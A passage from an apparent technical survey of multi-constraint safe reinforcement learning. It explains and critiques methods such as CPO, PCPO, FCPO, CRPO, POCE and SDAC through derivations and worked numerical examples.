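Suppose no policy can bring the sum of two excesses below 0.1. Each update adds $\eta_\lambda$ times the excesses to the multipliers, and resetting a negative multiplier to zero can only increase their sum. The sum therefore grows by at least $0.1\,\eta_\lambda$ per update. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches 10 within 10,000 updates and keeps growing. The multipliers also grow without bound in any finite CMDP with jointly infeasible limits, because the set of achievable costs is convex and so some weighted sum of the excesses always stays above a positive constant.

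As the multipliers grow, the reward has less influence on the policy, so many implementations, including RCPO, cap them. Yu and colleagues warn that a cap can make training settle at a point that is not a stationary point of the original problem. If the cap is below the value that a feasible problem needs, training can stop at a policy that still breaks a limit. If the limits are jointly infeasible, the caps determine how the violation is divided between the costs. With equal caps, changing the units of one cost can then change which limit the final policy breaks.

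## Solving for a safe step inside a trust region: CPO and projection methods

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, also puts a multiplier on each cost, but computes them from scratch at every update. It solves the local problem from the start of this report, with linearised costs and a trust region, and takes the resulting step. CPO aims to keep the policy within its limits throughout training, whereas a Lagrangian method may satisfy them only at the end.

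### From a bound on the cost to an update

CPO rests on a bound on how much a cost can change between two policies. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_{C_k}(\pi')\le J_{C_k}(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}_{C_k}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\big].$$

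The first two terms on the right are the surrogate cost, which assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The last term covers the error from that assumption. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

An algorithm that started from a feasible policy and kept the whole right-hand side below $d_k$ would never break a limit, and a matching bound on the return would ensure that the reward never fell. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the steps would be tiny. CPO therefore drops the error term and limits the KL divergence to $\delta$ instead. With the approximations described earlier, this becomes the local problem.

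A neural network may have many thousands of parameters, so CPO solves the dual of the local problem. Let $\mu$ be the multiplier on the trust region and $\lambda_k$ the multiplier on cost $k$. The Lagrangian is

$$g^{\top}x-\sum_k\lambda_k\,(c_k+b_k^{\top}x)-\mu\big(\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx-\delta\big),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$x=\frac1\mu\,H^{-1}\Big(g-\sum_k\lambda_kb_k\Big).$$

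Substituting this back leaves the dual problem

$$\min_{\mu>0,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\mu}\Big(g-\sum_k\lambda_kb_k\Big)^{\top}H^{-1}\Big(g-\sum_k\lambda_kb_k\Big)+\mu\delta-\sum_k\lambda_kc_k .$$

It is convex and has only $K+1$ unknowns. (Achiam and colleagues print the trust-region term at half this size, which corresponds to a trust region without the factor $\tfrac12$ and shortens the steps by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) For one cost, they give a closed-form solution. Each additional cost requires another conjugate gradient computation to find $H^{-1}b_k$.

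Suppose the policy in the numerical example starts at $(-0.10,-0.20)$, where both costs are 0.05 below their limits. The reward step $(0.08,0.06)$ would push cost 1 over its limit by 0.03. CPO turns the step to $(0.05,0.087)$, with $\lambda_1=0.45$, $\lambda_2=0$ and $\mu=6.9$. This takes cost 1 exactly to its limit and leaves cost 2 slightly below its own. The reward rises by 0.092 instead of 0.10. The next update reaches the best feasible policy at $(-0.05,-0.10)$. Neither step breaks a limit because the example is exactly linear.

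CPO's approximations are imperfect for neural networks, so it uses a line search to shorten the proposed step until the step satisfies the trust region and the limits on the sampled surrogate costs. This works well from a feasible policy, because a short enough step stays near a policy that meets the limits. But if a cost is already over its limit, a shorter step also reduces the excess by less.

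### How much violation the bound allows

If CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, the error term in the bound limits the damage. Pinsker's inequality bounds $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ by the square root of half the KL divergence, and so each cost satisfies

$$J_{C_k}(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d_k+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound holds for each cost separately, so adding costs does not weaken it. But it assumes that the expectations have no sampling error and that the update satisfies every surrogate constraint. It therefore doesn't cover the step CPO takes when the local problem has no solution.

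The bound is also very loose. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, with a cost limit of 5 or 10 in most tasks. At these settings, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_k$. If the cost is at most 1 per time step, its discounted total can't exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.035.

CPO did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle or to collect apples while avoiding bombs, and compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that took the same kind of trust-region steps. With a simple point-mass robot, CPO held the cost almost exactly at its limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually, but with the four-legged robot its cost spiked after about 350 updates, when the robot learned to run. Starting the Lagrange multiplier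 at 1,000 in the point-mass tasks kept the cost down but substantially reduced the return.

Part of CPO's success came from a safety margin. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This margin made up for almost all of the approximation error, although CPO came close to meeting the limits without it. Each of these tasks had a single constraint.

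### When the local problem has no solution

With one cost, there is a simple test for whether a permitted step can repair a violation. The shortest step that removes the excess $c_k$ has

$$\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx=\frac{c_k^2}{2\,b_k^{\top}H^{-1}b_k},$$

and the update is infeasible if this is greater than $\delta$. In the numerical example each cost passes this test by itself, although no permitted step repairs both, so testing each cost separately would miss the problem.

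When an update is infeasible, CPO's recovery step is the longest permitted step against the gradient of the violated cost:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b .$$

The ordinary update approaches this same direction as the overlap between the trust region and the safe region shrinks to a single point.

The formula contains only one gradient $b$. Achiam and colleagues derived the dual for any number of costs, but gave the recovery step and the full algorithm only for the single-constraint case they tested. Someone who applies CPO to several costs has to decide what $b$ should be when more than one limit is violated. The numerical example shows how much this choice matters. Negative values in the table mean the cost is below its limit.

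| Gradient used for recovery | Change of parameters | Cost 1 over limit | Cost 2 over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1 only | (-0.10, 0) | -0.05 | 0.11 |
| Cost 2 only | (0.06, -0.08) | 0.11 | -0.05 |
| Sum of both gradients | (-0.045, -0.089) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sum, with cost 2 in units one tenth the size | (0.053, -0.085) | 0.103 | -0.05 |

Correcting one violation more than doubles the other. Adding the gradients nearly corrects both, but only because the two gradients happen to have the same length. If we measure cost 2 in smaller units, its gradient dominates the sum, and cost 1 ends up twice as far over its limit as before.

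A recovery step for one cost can also push another cost over its limit. If only cost 1 were violated and cost 2 had 0.02 of room, a full recovery step to reduce cost 1 would push cost 2 over its limit by 0.04. Later methods recover differently. CRPO reduces one violated cost at a time, while gradient integration computes one recovery step from all the constraint gradients.

### Taking the reward step first

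Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the infeasible update by separating the two goals. Their method, PCPO, first takes the full trust-region step for the reward, ignoring the costs. It then moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised constraint. For one cost, the two steps are

$$x_R=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}H^{-1}g}}\,H^{-1}g,\qquad x=x_R-\max\Big(0,\frac{c+b^{\top}x_R}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\Big)L^{-1}b .$$

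The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. With $L=H$ the projection approximately minimises the KL divergence, while with $L=I$ it minimises the Euclidean distance between parameters.

If cost 1 were the only cost in the numerical example, the reward step $(0.08,0.06)$ would leave it 0.13 over its limit. PCPO's projection removes the excess and gives $(-0.05,0.06)$, which lowers the reward by 0.004. CPO would choose $(-0.05,0.087)$, which also brings the cost to its limit but raises the reward by 0.012. PCPO gets slightly less reward here because its projection does not use the remaining room in the trust region to increase the reward.

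In return, the projection always exists for a single cost whose gradient is not zero, since nothing forces the corrected policy to stay inside the trust region. If the current policy is feasible, it stays inside anyway when $L=H$, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. PCPO then has the same violation bound as CPO. If the current policy exceeds its limit by $c$, Yang and colleagues replace $\delta$ in the bound with

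$$\delta+\frac{c^2}{2\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b},$$

so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows. The proof also assumes that the policies meeting the limit form a convex set, which is doubtful for neural networks.

The choice of $L$ also affects where training stops. At the best policy on the edge of a single limit, $g$ is a multiple of $b$. PCPO with $L=H$ stops under that condition, but PCPO with $L=I$ stops when $H^{-1}g$ is a multiple of $b$. With $L=I$, training can therefore settle at a policy where a small change could still raise the reward without raising the cost. In the experiments, $L=I$ met the limits more reliably but its reward fluctuated, while $L=H$ gave steadier improvement.

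Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic simulations, again with one constraint per task. In one simulation, the agent controlled traffic lights and could keep a light red for at most seven seconds at a time. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward. But all methods used a trust-region size of $\delta=0.0001$, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. This may have favoured PCPO, because a smaller trust region makes CPO's local problem infeasible more often, while PCPO's projection can still leave the trust region.

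### Projecting onto several limits in turn

For several costs, Yang and colleagues suggest alternating projections, which correct the step for one limit after another. One pass may not be enough. In the numerical example, the reward step is $(0.08,0.06)$, and projecting it for cost 1 gives $(-0.05,0.06)$. Projecting that for cost 2 gives $(0.027,-0.042)$, which takes cost 2 to its limit but leaves cost 1 over its limit by 0.077, worse than before the update. The opposite order would leave cost 2 over its limit by 0.096.

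Repeating the cycle fixes this, provided that some step satisfies all the linearised constraints. Let $z$ be any such step. If $Py$ is the projection of $y$ onto one of the constraint sets, then

$$\lVert Py-z\rVert^2\le\lVert y-z\rVert^2-\lVert y-Py\rVert^2 .$$

Each correction therefore brings the step closer to $z$. The squared lengths of all the corrections can't add up to more than the initial squared distance from $z$, so the corrections shrink to zero, and so do the remaining violations. Lev Bregman published the general theorem for convex sets in 1965. The argument requires every projection to use the same distance measure.

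The angle between the gradients determines how long this takes. With two costs, once the corrections alternate between them, each full cycle multiplies the remaining violation by $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle measured with $L$. Reducing the violation to a hundredth of its size takes five cycles at a cosine of $-0.6$ and about 230 at $-0.99$. Each cycle takes fairly little work because it needs no new data from the environment.

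In the numerical example, the projections converge to $(-0.05,-0.10)$, which repairs both costs in a single update. The step is 12% longer than the trust region allows, which is harmless here because the costs are linear. But conflicting gradients can push the common solution much further away. For the three gradients at nearly 120 degrees, the joint repair step has length 5, which is 50 times the trust region's radius. A linear approximation of a neural network's costs is unlikely to hold at that distance. The alternating projections would also need thousands of cycles to get there, so any practical limit on cycles would largely determine the result.

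If the linearised constraints have no common solution, the projections do not converge. In the earlier one-parameter example, projecting onto each set in turn moves the step back and forth between $-0.05$ and $0.05$. Wherever the algorithm stops, one cost is at its limit and the other's excess has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The order of the projections, which the designer may have chosen arbitrarily, determines which limit the policy breaks.

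Even when the projections converge, they may not reach the point nearest to the reward step. A variant by Richard Dykstra finds the nearest point by keeping track of earlier corrections. The alternative is to impose all the constraints in one projection, as *MDPO* (2026) does for robots that manipulate objects. It first improves the policy's performance and then applies the joint projection, with a KL term to keep the corrected policy close to the one the reward step produced.

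*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) extends PCPO to learning from an existing baseline policy. Its convergence theorem, for projections onto two sets, covers a whole training run rather than a single update. For suitable step sizes, training approaches a point in both sets where small permitted changes bring almost no further improvement, so the theorem assumes that the sets overlap.

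### FPMCO and projection between probability distributions

*Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO), a projection method designed specifically for several constraints. According to a press notice about the work, Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), FPMCO splits the problem into smaller sub-problems and uses projections based on KL divergence to bring the policy into each constraint set. It uses only first derivatives, so it needs less computation than second-order methods such as CPO.

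Projecting probabilities instead of network parameters has a mathematical advantage. For a fixed distribution of states, the surrogate cost is exactly linear in the action probabilities. If $\pi_R$ is the policy after the reward step, the policy $\pi$ that meets one surrogate limit with the smallest divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_R)$ has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_R(a\mid s)\,e^{-\lambda A_C(s,a)},$$

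where $\lambda$ is just large enough to meet the limit. Actions with a high cost advantage become less likely, and the calculation never needs the matrix $H$. In a deep-learning method, the network still has to learn to reproduce these probabilities.

Suppose a problem has one state and two equally likely actions, with cost advantages of $1$ and $-1$, and the average advantage has to fall to $-0.1$. The projection changes the probabilities to 45% and 55%. If a second cost had the opposite advantages and needed the same reduction, its projection would change them to 55% and 45%. Projecting in KL divergence therefore does not resolve a conflict between costs. With many states, however, the policy may be able to lower one cost in some states and the other elsewhere.

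To test FPMCO, Han and colleagues built a benchmark called Safe Constrained Isaac Gym (SCIG), named after a robot simulator that runs on graphics processors. Frontiers Journals reports that FPMCO earned higher rewards than existing algorithms while meeting multiple safety constraints. Its notice omits the scores and the number of constraints per task, so it doesn't show how well FPMCO performs as constraints are added.

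### Penalties inside the trust region: FCPO

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the trust region but turn the limits into penalties. Let $e_k(\pi)$ be the surrogate estimate of how far policy $\pi$ exceeds limit $k$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the surrogate return. Their method, FCPO, solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\hat J(\pi)-\sigma\sum_k\max\big(0,e_k(\pi)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\delta .$$

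The current policy always satisfies the KL condition, so this problem is always feasible and needs no separate recovery rule. Without the trust region, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if $\sigma$ is at least as large as every optimal multiplier. In the numerical example, $\sigma=1.25$ would be enough to keep the policy at the best feasible point once it gets there.

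The penalty also provides the combined recovery step that CPO lacks. With $\sigma=20$ and both costs 0.05 over their limits, the solution is the step $(-0.042,-0.091)$, which leaves the costs 0.008 and 0.003 over. Measuring cost 2 in units one tenth the size changes these values to 0.011 and 0. The change of units has a much smaller effect here than on the sum of the gradients because the penalty on cost 2 disappears once that cost reaches its limit. For the same reason, a large margin on one cost cannot offset a violation of another, although it can with a Lagrangian.

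The penalty has a kink at each limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. Sun and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones. They give each cost an auxiliary variable $\xi_k$ that should equal $-e_k$, and repeat three steps. The policy update holds $\xi_k$ and the multipliers fixed and minimises

$$-\hat J(\pi)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_k\Big(e_k(\pi)+\xi_k+\frac{\lambda_k}{\rho}\Big)^2 .$$

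Then $\xi_k$ takes the value that best balances the penalty against the mismatch with $-e_k$, and finally $\lambda_k$ increases by $\rho\,(e_k+\xi_k)$. Combining the last two steps gives

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\min\big(\sigma,\max(0,\lambda_k+\rho\,e_k)\big).$$

This is the ordinary Lagrangian multiplier update, capped at $\sigma$. Unlike the ordinary method, FCPO can repeat the update several times on the same batch of data, and its squared term makes the policy react to the present excess as well as the accumulated one. Sun and colleagues compare this to PID control of multipliers. They use PPO for the policy step and stop when the KL divergence becomes too large, so the trust region is only approximate.

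An idealised version of the algorithm, which solves each update exactly and includes the error terms that CPO drops, never increases the total violation if $\sigma$ is large enough. With several costs, one violation can still grow while another shrinks by more. For example, two violations of 0.05 could become 0.09 and 0.

Sun and colleagues designed the method for any number of costs but tested it on eight tasks with one cost each, all with a limit of 25. FCPO met the limit in six tasks, compared with four for CPO, and earned the highest reward in all eight. The largest difference was on a simulated swimmer, where FCPO earned 147 at a cost of 19.4 and CPO earned 39 at a cost of 26.7. FCPO exceeded the limit in the two tasks of driving to a goal, with average costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Changing $\sigma$ from 5 to 40 made little difference to the rewards, and no setting brought the cost of either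 goal task within the limit.

Sun and colleagues trained the policies with only one random seed and evaluated them with ten, so the reported spread does not measure variation between training runs. In one of the driving tasks, CPO and a penalty method called P3O have identical means and standard deviations for both reward and cost, which is probably a copying error. If so, CPO may have met the limit in that task as well.

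## Repairing one violated limit at a time: CRPO

CPO's recovery step uses a single cost gradient, which leaves open what to do when a policy breaks several limits. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, answer that any violated cost will do. Their method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, has no multipliers and never solves a constrained problem. Each update is an ordinary reinforcement learning step for either the reward or one cost:

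1. Estimate the return and every cost of the current policy.
2. If every cost is at most $d_k+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, add the policy to a set $\mathcal{N}_0$ and take a step that raises the reward.
3. Otherwise, choose any cost above $d_k+\eta$ and take a step that lowers it.

After $T$ updates, CRPO returns a policy picked at random from $\mathcal{N}_0$.

CRPO can take its steps with any standard learner, such as TRPO or PPO. The designer still has to choose a step size and a tolerance, but has no Lagrange multipliers to initialise or tune. CRPO also avoids the delay while multipliers adjust, because it can switch between improving the reward and reducing a cost at every update.

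Switching between an objective and a constraint goes back to Boris Polyak's 1967 work in convex optimisation. In 2016, Lan and Zhou published a version for noisy data and a single convex constraint. CRPO extends this approach to several costs that are not convex in the policy.

### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, a policy with one adjustable parameter per state-action pair, and natural gradient steps from any starting policy. If the step size and the tolerance both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, then with high probability

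$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{out}})]\le\frac{B}{\sqrt T},\qquad \mathbb{E}[J_{C_k}(\pi_{\text{out}})]-d_k\le\frac{B}{\sqrt T}\;\text{ for all }k .$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy, the expectation is over the random pick from $\mathcal{N}_0$, and $B$ is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$. The theorem requires that a feasible policy exist, but not that Slater's condition hold.

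The proof tracks how far the current policy is from $\pi^*$. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_t)$, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Leaving out estimation errors, a natural gradient step of size $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)\le D_t-D_{t+1}+\alpha^2M\quad\text{for a reward step,}$$

$$\alpha\big(J_{C_k}(\pi_t)-J_{C_k}(\pi^*)\big)\le D_t-D_{t+1}+\alpha^2M\quad\text{for a step on cost }k,$$

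where $M$ depends only on the size of the problem. CRPO takes a cost step only when that cost is more than $\eta$ over its limit, and $\pi^*$ is within the limit, so the left-hand side of the second inequality is at least $\alpha\eta$. Adding up all $T$ updates cancels the intermediate divergences. If $N_c$ is the number of cost steps, then

$$\alpha\sum_{t\in\mathcal{N}_0}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\big)+\alpha\eta N_c\;\le\;D_0+\alpha^2MT .$$

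With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the right-hand side stays bounded as $T$ grows. Xu and colleagues choose $\eta$ so that $\alpha\eta T$ is at least twice the right-hand side. The updates therefore can't all be cost steps, so $\mathcal{N}_0$ is not empty. If the policies in $\mathcal{N}_0$ earn at least as much reward as $\pi^*$ on average, there is no reward gap to bound. If they earn less, the first sum is positive, so at most half the updates are cost steps. The total gap over the remaining updates, of which there are at least $T/2$, is at most $(D_0+\alpha^2MT)/\alpha$, so the average gap is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The cost bound follows because every policy in $\mathcal{N}_0$ passed the test in step 2.

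This also explains why any violated cost will do. A cost step may raise another cost, but it still brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$, provided the tolerance is large enough for the step size. The numerical example has a simple version of this condition. A step of length $s$ against the unit gradient of a cost with excess $c$ changes the squared distance to the best feasible policy by at most

$$s^2-2sc ,$$

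so the policy gets closer whenever $c>s/2$. If the excess is smaller than that, the step can overshoot and take the policy further away.

Conflict between the costs affects the bound only through the starting distance $D_0$. If the starting policy picks all actions with equal probability, $D_0$ is at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|$, regardless of how many costs there are or how much they conflict. But the bound is very loose. With 50 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the constants in the proof allow a violation of at least $140{,}000/\sqrt T$, although no discounted cost can exceed 100. Reducing this bound to 1 would take about 20 billion updates. Each update also needs accurate estimates, and the theorem allows roughly $T$ rounds of value learning per update.

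A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks of width $m$, under further assumptions about the data and the value functions. It gives the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate but adds an error proportional to $m^{-1/8}$, so halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues compare this rate with that of an earlier primal-dual method, which guaranteed only that the violation would fall as $T^{-1/4}$. At that rate, cutting the violation to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many updates, versus 100 times for CRPO.

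### Four steps to repair two limits

Suppose CRPO starts the numerical example with cost 1, uses steps of length 0.1 and has no tolerance.

| Step | Cost 1 over limit | Cost 2 over limit | Distance to best feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.112 |
| Lower cost 1 | -0.05 | 0.11 | 0.112 |
| Lower cost 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| Lower cost 1 | -0.09 | 0.07 | 0.092 |
| Lower cost 2 | -0.03 | -0.03 | 0.067 |

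CRPO takes four steps to repair the policy, although two permitted steps in the right direction would be enough. Each step lowers one cost by 0.10 but raises the other by 0.06, so two steps, one for each cost, lower each by only 0.04. The four steps reduce the reward by 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the shortest joint repair. With a tolerance of 0.01, CRPO would have stopped repairing after two steps, when the policy was very close to the best feasible one. The third step moves the policy further from the best feasible one because the excess of 0.01 is much smaller than half the step length.

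If training continues under the same rule, the policy repeats a cycle of 12 updates. Four of them raise the reward, five lower cost 1 and three lower cost 2. CRPO has no multipliers, but the frequency of its cost steps plays the same role. For every reward step, it takes 1.25 steps on cost 1 and 0.75 on cost 2, and these ratios equal the optimal Lagrange multipliers. They are equal because the steps in a cycle must cancel, so $4g=5b_1+3b_2$.

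The cycle also shows why the theorem does not apply to the last policy. Eight of the 12 policies break a limit, by up to 0.07. The four policies that enter $\mathcal{N}_0$ are all feasible, but their average reward is 0.07 below that of the best feasible policy. Shorter steps would reduce both the violations and the loss of reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that this alternation between reward and cost updates led to later methods with softer switching.

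### How the waste grows

With two unit gradients at an angle $\varphi$, every unit of distance travelled against either gradient lowers the sum of the two excesses by $1+\cos\varphi$. If both excesses start at $e$ and end at exactly zero, the total distance is therefore $2e/(1+\cos\varphi)$, whatever the order of the steps. By the earlier formula for the shortest joint repair, repairing one cost at a time multiplies the distance by

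$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\varphi}} .$$

This factor is 1.4 when the gradients are at right angles, 2.2 when the cosine is $-0.6$, and 14 when it is $-0.99$. In the last case, CRPO needs about 100 steps of length 0.1 to remove two excesses of 0.05, while a method that moved straight towards the joint solution would need eight.

More costs make this worse, even if no pair conflicts strongly. Suppose each pair of unit gradients has a cosine of $-0.3$ and every cost is 0.05 over its limit. CRPO then takes 2 steps to repair two costs, 6 for three and 20 for four, while the direct route would take 1, 2 and 4. Repairing one cost raises all the others, so with four costs a full round of steps lowers each one by only 0.01.

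For the three gradients that point exactly 120 degrees apart, CRPO's steps trace a triangle and return to the start. If each gradient also has a component of 0.01 in a third dimension, CRPO eventually repairs all three costs, but it takes about 5,000 steps, compared with 50 by the direct route.

CRPO could instead use the shortest step that brings the chosen cost back to its limit, as Belouadah and colleagues do for a single cost. Repairing costs in turn would then be the same as PCPO's alternating projections, except that PCPO can repeat its projections on one batch of data, while CRPO estimates the costs again after every step. CRPO would therefore need more data when costs conflict, but the fresh estimates would also correct errors in the linear approximation.

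CRPO doesn't specify which violated cost to reduce, so later implementations add their own rule. *LOCU* (2026) samples a cost with probability proportional to its violation in its version of CRPO. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) describes CRPO as reducing the largest violation. The rule hardly matters in the two-cost example, because only one limit is still violated after most steps. It can matter with more costs, and both rules depend on the units used to measure each cost. If two costs have equal violations and we switch one to units a tenth the size, proportional sampling picks that cost with probability 10/11.

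### What the original experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems with two costs each. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole for up to 200 time steps. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in any of five narrow bands of the track, and the other counts those with the pole tilted by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum upwards by applying torque at a joint. Both costs penalise torque in one direction, one while the first link swings anticlockwise and the other while the second link does.

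The experiments compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region learner, over 10 random seeds. CRPO brought the costs below their limits much sooner and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The Lagrangian method also met the limits eventually, but it tended to over- or under-enforce them and earned less reward. Its best multiplier step size was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot, so a value tuned on one task would have been off by a factor of ten on the other. Changing CRPO's tolerance from 0.5 to 10 made almost no difference on Acrobot.

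These results support the claim that CRPO is easier to tune, but they provide little evidence about how it handles conflicting costs. In Acrobot, an agent can avoid both costs by never applying the penalised torque. Cartpole may involve some conflict, since the cart usually starts in the central band and the pole has to lean for the cart to move away. Xu and colleagues did not measure the angle between the cost gradients or compare CRPO with CPO or PID multipliers.

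### POCE: switching with a fixed dataset

*POCE* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies switching to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from existing data. It combines a limit on the total cost with a limit that should hold at every time step. For example, a self-driving car might be allowed to exceed the speed limit briefly, but never to collide with anything.

To handle the second kind of limit, POCE keeps track of the highest cost so far, $M_t$, and records only increases in it:

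$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0).$$

If the costs in an episode are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the running maximum $M_t$ increases by 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. These increases add up to 0.6, the highest cost in the episode. CRPO's rule can therefore handle a limit on each step as a limit on an expected total, as long as the policy can observe $M_t$. The limit applies to the average maximum, so single episodes can still exceed it.

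Like CRPO, POCE raises the reward when both limits hold and otherwise lowers one violated cost, with no preference if both are violated. It is also more cautious about actions missing from the data, because the agent can't test its estimates for them. It lowers their estimated reward, and for their costs it uses the highest estimate among several actions that are plausible under a model of the data. It also checks the limits against the highest cost estimate in a batch instead of the average, so it switches to cost steps sooner.

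Guan and colleagues compared POCE with three other offline methods on two Safety Gym navigation tasks, using three datasets per task and a limit of 5 on the total cost. They extended the other methods with Lagrange multipliers to handle both kinds of limit. POCE's average cost was within the limit in all six cases, though it was exactly 5.00 in one. Of the other methods, one met the limit in two cases, one in a single case and one in none. Averaged over the six cases, POCE had a reward of 13.1 and exceeded the per-step limit 0.09% of the time, while the best figures among the other methods were 12.6 and 0.19%.

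It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from switching, because Guan and colleagues did not test the same cautious cost estimates with multipliers instead of switching. The estimates were clearly important, since POCE no longer met the limit on total cost when they were removed.

### Recent variants and analyses

CRPO returns a random policy from $\mathcal{N}_0$, even if it has found a much better one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proposes a variant, RRPO, that keeps track of the best policy. RRPO treats the reward as one more constraint, whose threshold is the highest return so far among policies that meet the limits. As printed, the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged whenever it raises this threshold, so the same policy would then meet the new threshold too. An implementation presumably has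 to set the threshold slightly above the current return.

RRPO is designed for environments with uncertain transition probabilities. Its theorem has CRPO's $1/\sqrt T$ rate plus an error that is proportional to the uncertainty and doesn't shrink with more training. The first version of the paper mistakenly left this error out, which came to light in a discussion on OpenReview. In a small grid world with a single constraint, RRPO learned a longer path that remained safe on slippery ground, while CRPO learned the shortest path. But CRPO was trained without allowance for slipping, so the experiment doesn't show whether remembering the best policy helped.

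*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* suggests that switching may be a poor fit for this uncertain setting. Its method minimises an objective and reduces the costs only when the largest violation exceeds the objective divided by a constant $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, this rule approaches CRPO's, but the paper's guarantee on the objective disappears. This is consistent with RRPO's theorem, which allows for a permanent error.

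Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, give a guarantee for the last policy instead of a randomly chosen one. They study problems that become convex after a change of variables, as a CMDP does when visit frequencies describe the policy. The algorithm works even if the change of variables is unknown. It repeatedly solves an easier problem, which adds a penalty for moving far from the current point and slightly shifts the constraint. Each of these problems satisfies Slater's condition, even if the original does not, and a switching method can solve it. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in both the objective and the constraint takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations.

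Fatkhullin and colleagues analyze the case of one constraint but say that the analysis extends to several. One can, for example, treat the largest excess as a single constraint, which again gives the rule of repairing the worst violation first. Their experiments were on least-squares and geometric programming problems, so they don't show whether the method works with neural network policies and noisy cost estimates.

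## Repairing all violated limits together: gradient integration in SDAC

CRPO took four steps to repair the violations in the numerical example because each step to lower one cost partly undid the previous step on the other. Kim and colleagues' safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) avoids this with gradient integration, which computes a single recovery step from all the cost gradients. They used SDAC to train their legged robots.

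The idea of merging gradients comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once and a step that helps one task can harm another. PCGrad, a method from that field, removes the conflicting part of one gradient at a time, whereas gradient integration solves one small optimisation problem that covers all the costs.

### The normal update and its cost estimates

When the local problem has a solution, SDAC takes the same kind of step as CPO. Unlike CPO, it learns from data that earlier policies collected, and it can add a small bonus to the return for random behaviour.

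SDAC can also make its limits stricter for unpredictable policies. It replaces the expected cost with

$$F_k(\pi)=J_{C_k}(\pi)+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Std}(Z_k),$$

where $Z_k$ is the discounted total of cost $k$ in one episode, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ the second term is zero, and $F_k$ is the ordinary expected cost. With $\alpha=0.25$, $F_k$ is the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations. A policy whose cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 then scores 3.27, so it breaks a limit of 2.5 that it meets on average.

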